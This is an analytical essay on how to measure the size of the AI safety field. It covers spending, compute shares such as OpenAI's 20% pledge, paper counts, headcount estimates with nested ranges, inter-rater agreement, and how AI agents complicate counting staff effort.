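Public agencies other than safety institutes also fund safety work. AI Forge, a program of the US research agencies DARPA and the National Science Foundation, offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work on subjects such as interpretability and control. A search limited to safety institutes' budgets could miss these awards.

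### Salaries and computing inside companies

Companies don't publish their payrolls, so estimates of their salary spending usually multiply a headcount by an assumed cost per person. Glass.ai found 373 safety staff at four companies, who would cost $112 million at $300,000 each or $373 million at $1 million each. The lower figure is close to what one nonprofit grantmaking organization in the bulletin offers its software engineers, so it is probably too low for the leading AI companies. Including post-training staff because they work on RLHF would raise the estimate. Higher pay also raises spending without adding any researchers.

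Computing figures have begun to appear. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* included a measure of how the company allocates its computing. Safety work used about 6% of the computing for AI research and development between July 13 and July 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That week may not be typical, and the 6% is a share of research computing only. If research used half of the company's computing and customers used the rest, safety work would account for about 3% of the total.

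OpenAI's nearest figure covers computing used in ongoing operations, whereas Anthropic's is a share of research. OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). If that means 20 units of monitoring for every 100 units of other work, monitoring takes 20 of 120 units, or 17%. Because the two companies' figures measure different things, they don't show that OpenAI devotes three times as much computing to safety as Anthropic. Monitoring should count toward total safety spending but not toward safety research.

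### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" to the alignment of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Because of the words "to date", computing power that OpenAI acquired after July 2023 did not increase the commitment. People often describe the promise more broadly, as a fifth of OpenAI's computing power for safety.

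The period the promise covered was less clear. One source told Kahn (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024) that the team never learned whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the remainder in the fourth. The table shows what each reading would mean for a company that had 100 units of computing in 2023 and doubled its supply every year, for a four-year total of 1,500 units.

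| Reading of the pledge | Units in year 1 | Units over four years | Share of all computing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% of everything, including later purchases | 20 | 300 | 20% |
| 20% of the 2023 supply every year | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
| 5% of the 2023 supply every year | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
| 1% of the 2023 supply for three years, then 17% | 1 | 20 | 1.3% |

Only the first reading conflicts with the wording, and it is the one that most people would take from the short version.

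OpenAI also pledged the computing to a problem rather than to its new Superalignment team. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute, so their computing could count too. It described the team's work as additional to existing efforts to make products such as ChatGPT safer, which suggests that routine product safety should not count.

In May 2024, when OpenAI disbanded the team, about half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn that it had never received close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. They said managers had repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The sources disagreed about when the trouble began, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

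This is good evidence that the team got far less than it expected. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI broke the literal promise, because the four years run until July 2027 and the company could claim to be saving most of the computing for the end. Timing still matters for safety. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides its computing among capabilities research, safety research and customers. Under the model's main assumptions, safety computing taken from customers should come early. A spending estimate should include only the computing that researchers received, not what a company promised.

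### A third of research budgets

In 2023, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. This leaves similar questions open, such as whether the budget includes computing. If a company spends $6 billion on computing for research and $3 billion on research staff, a third of the total is $3 billion, but a third of the budget without computing is only $1 billion.

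The period matters because budgets grow quickly. If the company set this year's safety budget at a third of last year's $9 billion total, safety would receive $3 billion. If the total then doubled to $18 billion, that would be 17% of this year's budget.

The target covers a broader purpose than OpenAI's pledge, so a company could meet it largely by reclassifying privacy engineers and product testers as safety staff. Any published share of spending would therefore need a list of the work it includes.

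If a company divided its research money as Anthropic divided its research computing in that July week, it would have to raise safety's share from 6% to 33% to meet the target without reclassifying any spending. Within a fixed budget, safety spending would have to grow more than fivefold. If the company cut nothing else, safety spending would have to grow nearly eightfold, from 6 to 47 units for every 94 units spent on other research.

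More recent proposals concern computing power. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a little-noticed forum post, proposes that companies commit 25% of their compute to safety once models reach a set score on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. The figure is based on a loose analogy with the share of a nuclear plant's capital cost that goes to safety. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed minimum shares for customers and for "transparent" safety research. Transparency would at least let outsiders check what a company had counted as safety research. Gan also finds that, in the model, committing to a fixed share in advance has little downside unless safety work also advances capabilities. Research that advances both safety and capabilities is therefore a problem for pledges as well as for counts.

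### Trust and safety

Meta's spending shows how large a company's total can be when "safety" covers its whole platform. The company invested more than $13 billion in safety and security between 2016 and 2021, according to Reuters' *Facebook spent over $13 billion on safety, security since 2016* (2021). In October 2024, Meta's head of public policy in Canada told members of parliament that the figure was more than $50 billion (openparliament.ca, 2024).

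The two statements are hard to reconcile. The first implies spending of roughly $2.5 billion a year, and the difference between them implies about $12 billion a year after that, yet Meta reported 40,000 safety and security staff both times. The official may have meant Canadian dollars, which would explain part of the jump, or Meta may have started counting more kinds of cost.

Meta's *Privacy Progress Update* gives another figure, more than $8 billion for privacy since 2019. Neither safety statement says whether it includes that money, so adding the $8 billion could count the same money twice.

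### Purchases of AI assurance

AI assurance means testing, auditing and similar services that give buyers evidence about an AI system. DSIT, the British technology department, surveyed the national market in *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI*. Frontier Economics, the consultancy that measured the market, describes the market's aim in *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* as building confidence in AI systems by providing evidence of safety. That aim covers much more than catastrophic risk.

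The study found 524 firms that supply assurance goods and services, with about 12,572 employees and £1.01 billion in gross value added. *What is AI assurance*, from BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, says that only 84 of the firms specialize in assurance and that they account for about £360 million. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* adds that independent assurance firms are a relatively small part of the market. An estimate of outside audits should therefore not use the whole £1.01 billion.

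Gross value added is the value of what a firm produces minus the goods and services it buys to produce it, so it also differs from what customers spend. An auditor who charges £100,000 and buys £30,000 of computing adds £70,000. In the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024*, the AI sector as a whole had revenue of £23.9 billion and gross value added of £11.8 billion. If assurance had the same ratio of revenue to gross value added, its sales would be around £2 billion.

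| Source of the figure | Amount | Period | What it measures |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | 2025 | Grants committed, some for several years |
| DSIT | £1.01 billion | 2024 | Value added by firms selling assurance |
| Meta | over $50 billion | 2016–2024 | A company's total for safety and security |

These sums measure different things, even when converted to yearly rates. Meta's average of about $6 billion a year is about 17 times Coefficient Giving's commitments for 2025, but Meta would spend most of it even without advanced AI, because a social network has to deal with fraud and abuse. Companies buy assurance largely so that they can use or sell AI with confidence. Of the three, only the grants would mostly go elsewhere if donors stopped worrying about advanced AI.

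A narrow total should therefore start with the grants and add identifiable government and company spending on catastrophic risk. A broad total can include assurance, measured by what customers pay, and the part of trust and safety that deals with harm from AI. If that part is 1% of Meta's yearly average, it would add about $60 million, but at 10% it would add $600 million, more than all the philanthropic grants in the bulletin for 2025.

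## Adding up the count and reporting a range

Once an estimator has decided how to treat each kind of work, anyone with the published lists can recalculate the total under different rules. For papers, a reasonable change of definition usually shifts the total by a factor of two to four, while searching a different set of papers can shift it by a factor of nearly a hundred. For people, most decisions add or remove a few hundred FTEs, but counting compliance staff and content moderators can add thousands.

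### Papers

Suppose someone estimating the field's size thinks that researchers would study interpretability, alignment training, adversarial robustness and red-teaming even if nobody worried about catastrophes. Excluding those four topics removes 657 + 457 + 298 + 286 = 1,698 of the 2,328 safety papers in the conference tracker. The remaining 630 lower the safety share of all accepted papers from 4.2% to 1.1%.

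More than half of the 630 papers are about safeguards (199) or scalable oversight (164). An estimator who removed red-teaming because companies need it for their products should probably remove many of the safeguards papers for the same reason. Keeping only dangerous-capability evaluations, monitoring, scheming, control and deliberately misaligned models would leave 156 papers, a fifteenth of the original total. That is too strict for most purposes because it leaves out nearly all research on training safer models.

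A broader definition raises the total. Roytburg and Miller found 2,874 pure safety papers, 609 mixed papers and 2,959 pure ethics papers. Counting all three groups gives 6,442 papers, or 2.2 times the pure safety count. Their keyword lists matched 91% of known safety papers but only 80% of known ethics papers, so correcting for the missing papers would raise the factor to about 2.4. That correction may still be too small, because the known papers came from the same surveys as the keywords.

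In both examples, the set of papers searched stays the same, so the whole change comes from the definition. Comparing two different counts is harder. ETO found about 30,000 safety articles from 2017–2022, while the tracker found 114 from 2019–2022, which makes ETO's count 263 times as large. A simple formula splits the gap:

ratio of counts = ratio of papers searched × ratio of safety shares

ETO's 30,000 articles were about 2% of AI research, so it must have searched roughly 1.5 million articles. The tracker searched 16,042 papers for those four years, and 0.7% of them were about safety. ETO therefore searched 94 times as many papers and counted 2.8 times as large a share of them as safety work. Its count is about eight doublings larger than the tracker's, with about six and a half doublings due to searching more papers and one and a half due to counting a larger share.

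| Comparison | Ratio of counts | From the papers searched | From the share counted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tracker, with and without the four topics | 3.7 | 1 | 3.7 |
| Roytburg and Miller, with and without ethics and mixed papers | 2.2 | 1 | 2.2 |
| ETO (2017–2022) and tracker (2019–2022) | 263 | 94 | 2.8 |
| ETO and tracker, both 2019–2024 | 96 | 59 | 1.6 |

The split between ETO and the tracker is rough, partly because ETO rounds its share. If the true share was anywhere from 1.5% to 2.5%, the population factor could be between 75 and 125 and the share factor between 2.1 and 3.5. The years in the third row also differ. More importantly, the last column reflects more than the difference in definitions, because the classifiers make different mistakes and safety research may be more or less common at the three conferences than in the journals and smaller conferences that ETO also searched.

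Comparing papers from the same conferences removes most of the difference in population. Roytburg and Miller counted 2,046 of 33,985 papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, or 6.0%, as being about safety or ethics. Their data cover 2020 to 2024, plus ICLR 2025. The tracker's safety share was 2.0% for 2020–2024 and 3.2% for 2020–2025, so its share for their period should be somewhere in between. Their broader definition therefore includes two to three times as many papers as the tracker's. The safety shares from ETO and the tracker differ by a factor of 2.8, which is in the same range, so the difference in definition could plausibly explain most of that gap.

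These factors change over time. The share factor between ETO and the tracker fell from 2.8 to 1.6 when the data were extended to 2024, because safety papers at the three conferences multiplied. Using the older factor to convert a recent narrow count into a broad one would give a figure that is much too high.

### People

The two lists in the 2025 headcount add up to 620 + 489 = 1,109 FTEs. Removing the smaller of the two Apart Research entries lowers the total to 1,099, assuming the larger entry is right. Counting only a quarter (also an assumption) of the 55 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre, the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute lowers it further to 1,058.

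An estimator excluding the most contested roles could then remove 79 FTEs at advocacy groups, 38 at MATS and Constellation, and 15 at Coefficient Giving. Excluding capability evaluators would remove another 60, if 40 of the 100 FTEs at METR, Apollo Research and AISI do other safety work. The total would fall by 192, to 866. The table below keeps these 192 FTEs and adds groups mostly missing from the headcount.

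The headcount includes 105 people on companies' technical teams who work full time on safety or interpretability. Its author estimated this number partly from published research agendas and acknowledged that many other employees might spend some of their time on safety. Replacing the 105 with Glass.ai's broader count of 373, reported by Mint, adds 268 people.

**Academics.** Roytburg and Miller found 9,634 authors who had written only pure safety papers, 1,233 of them with at least two. About three-quarters of the tracker's safety papers have no known link to a safety organization. If the same proportion of the 1,233 authors work outside the listed organizations and spend half their time on safety, they add 462 FTEs. This leaves out the 8,401 authors with a single paper. If three-quarters of them also worked outside those organizations and spent 5% of their time on safety, they would add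 another 315 FTEs.

**Compliance staff and moderators.** If about 43,500 IAPP members do some AI governance work and spend 5% of their time on it, they add 2,175 FTEs. Counting a tenth of Meta's 40,000 safety and security staff adds another 4,000. The 5% and the tenth are both assumptions.

| Step | Change | Total | Basis |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| The two published lists | | 1,109 | Published estimate |
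| Remove one Apart Research entry | −10 | 1,099 | Assumes the larger entry is right |
| Count a quarter of three institutes | −41 | 1,058 | Assumed share |
| Use Glass.ai's company figures | +268 | 1,326 | Published estimate, broader rule |
| Add academics | +462 | 1,788 | Assumed shares |
| Add compliance staff | +2,175 | 3,963 | Assumed number and hours |
| Add a tenth of Meta's staff | +4,000 | 7,963 | Assumed share |
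| Add the rest of Meta's staff | +36,000 | 43,963 | Company total |

Counting all of Meta's safety and security staff takes the total directly from 3,963 to 43,963, an 11-fold increase, while no earlier step much more than doubles it. Meta alone accounts for 91% of the field in the last row.

The number of FTEs each step adds is a better guide to its importance than the percentage increase, which depends on the order of the steps. Compliance staff more than double the total here, but they would have tripled it if the estimator had added them straight after the institutes. The larger totals also do not describe the field at any one time, because Meta's figure is from January 2024 and Olson published Glass.ai's in March 2026.

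### Reporting the result

Anyone estimating the size of the field should first say what the figure is for, because that determines which of these groups to count. A university planning a course in technical safety needs to know how many technical researchers there are. A charity planning a job directory might also want to count campaigners and fellowship staff.

The published rule should come with decisions on specific cases. Roytburg and Miller printed the instructions they gave their language model, including examples. A paper on making language models less likely to generate harmful content passes, while one on protecting a system from traditional cyberattacks fails. Papers about a dataset or survey also fail unless they contribute something new to safety or ethics. That exclusion tells readers that the count may be missing some papers that introduce benchmarks, which they couldn't learn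 from a one-line definition of AI safety.

Two people should then classify the same random sample without seeing each other's answers. The share of items on which they agree is not enough, because agreement can be high by chance when few items are about safety. If two readers each label 2% of papers as safety at random, they will agree on about 96% of them. A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

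kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Chance agreement depends on how often each reader says yes. The two readers in ETO's test agreed on 75% of articles. If each had said yes to half the articles, chance agreement would have been 50% and their kappa would have been 0.5.

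The estimator should publish the raw counts so that readers can check the calculation. Roytburg and Miller report a kappa of 0.925 for their two annotators, but they also report agreement on 111 of 120 papers, which is exactly 92.5%, so the figure seems to be percent agreement. If each annotator had accepted half of the papers, the true kappa would have been 0.85. That is still high, but all of those papers had passed a keyword search, so the test could not measure how many relevant papers the search missed.

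A single range of about 500 to 44,000 people would be of little use, because most of its width comes from different definitions, not from uncertainty about how many people fit each one. It is better to give **nested totals**, where each total includes everyone in the narrower one before it, with a separate range for each. The next table does this using rounded versions of the figures above.

| Who counts | FTEs | Range |
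|---|---:|---:|
| Technical researchers | 510 | 460–530 |
| Also capability evaluators, policy researchers and regulators | 930 | 890–940 |
| Also campaigners, grantmakers and fellowship staff | 1,060 | 1,020–1,070 |
| Also other company safety staff and academics | 1,800 | 1,400–2,400 |
| Also compliance staff | 4,000 | 1,900–6,700 |
| Also moderators of AI outputs at Meta | 8,000 | 2,300–15,000 |

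The ranges in the table come from changing the assumptions:

- Either Apart Research entry may be the right one.
- Between 20 and 60 of the 100 FTEs at the evaluation organizations do other safety work.
- The three institutes' safety share is between 10% and 50%.
- Between half and 84% of the academics work outside the listed organizations, and they spend between a quarter and all of their time on safety.
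- Compliance staff spend 1–10% of their time on AI governance.
- Between 1% and 20% of Meta's safety and security staff moderate AI outputs.

Each range runs from the sum of all the low values to the sum of all the high values, so it is wider than it would be if some of the errors canceled out.

But the first three ranges are too narrow, because they depend on most of the headcount's entries being correct. In 2022 the same author's growth model predicted 484 active technical FTEs for 2025, 22% below the 620 on the later list. Some of that difference may be real growth beyond the model's prediction, and some may come from a better search. Allowing another 20% in each direction would be sensible until someone checks a sample of organizations.

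An estimator could report similar nested totals for papers, using the tracker's scores for how central safety is to each paper. Each total would count the papers at or above a given score, so the estimator wouldn't have to include or exclude all 657 interpretability papers as a group.

### Comparing safety with the rest of AI

A ratio needs the same counting rule for its numerator and denominator. CSET estimates that about 519,000 people in the United States were working in AI development in March 2026. It counts only jobs that require specialized knowledge and contribute directly to building AI systems, and leaves out people who use AI tools in other jobs or whose work AI may change. Earlier estimates that combined these groups were much larger.

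Dividing the 510 technical researchers by CSET's figure gives 0.1%, and dividing the broadest total of 43,963 by it gives 8.5%. Neither percentage is a fair comparison, because the researchers work all over the world and CSET's figure covers only the United States. The broadest total also includes lawyers and content moderators, and CSET would not count people in comparable jobs at an AI company. A safety total that includes compliance staff at banks should be compared with an AI total that includes people who use AI at banks.

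A fairer method would be to draw a random sample from the 519,000 people CSET counted and find out how many of them work on safety. If 5 out of 1,000 people sampled did, the estimate would be about 2,600 people, with a 95% range of roughly 800 to 6,000. That range is wide, but both numbers in the ratio would describe the same country and the same kind of job.

A January 2026 analysis of AI companies' publications, *how much of ai labs research is safety*, also applies one rule to both sides. It uses a language model to estimate, from each title, the probabilities that the work is about safety, capabilities or something else. It then rounds the safety probability to yes or no, which could hide a lot of mixed work. Applying the same rule also does not make the sources comparable. The analysis warns against comparing Google DeepMind directly with OpenAI and Anthropic, because listing a paper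 in an index is different from putting a post on the front page of a company's website.

### When AI agents do some of the work

Headcounts become a worse measure of effort as AI systems take over more of the research. In a small example from 2026, the conference tracker used a language model to read 55,794 titles and abstracts. At three minutes each, this would have taken a person about 2,790 hours, or roughly a year and a half of full-time work, and a headcount of the project would not include it.

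Sorting abstracts is routine, but AI agents, which use tools to carry out longer tasks, can also write code and run experiments. There is no good rate for converting their work into FTEs. In June 2026 METR could not reliably measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon even on software tasks, which are easier to score than research. And if an estimator counted each agent as one person, a company could multiply its count in minutes by running more agents.

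AI agents can change the balance between safety and capabilities work while staff numbers stay the same. Suppose a company has 10 safety researchers and 100 capabilities researchers, so safety has 9% of the research staff. Agents then do the work of 5 more safety researchers and 100 more capabilities researchers. Safety's share of the work falls to 15 out of 215, or 7%, but its share of the headcount is still 9%.

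Estimators should report the computing used for safety research alongside FTEs. Anthropic's 2026 figure of 6% for one week in July makes this possible for at least one company. Computing is an imperfect measure too, because an agent can use a lot of it on an experiment that fails or that nobody has time to check.
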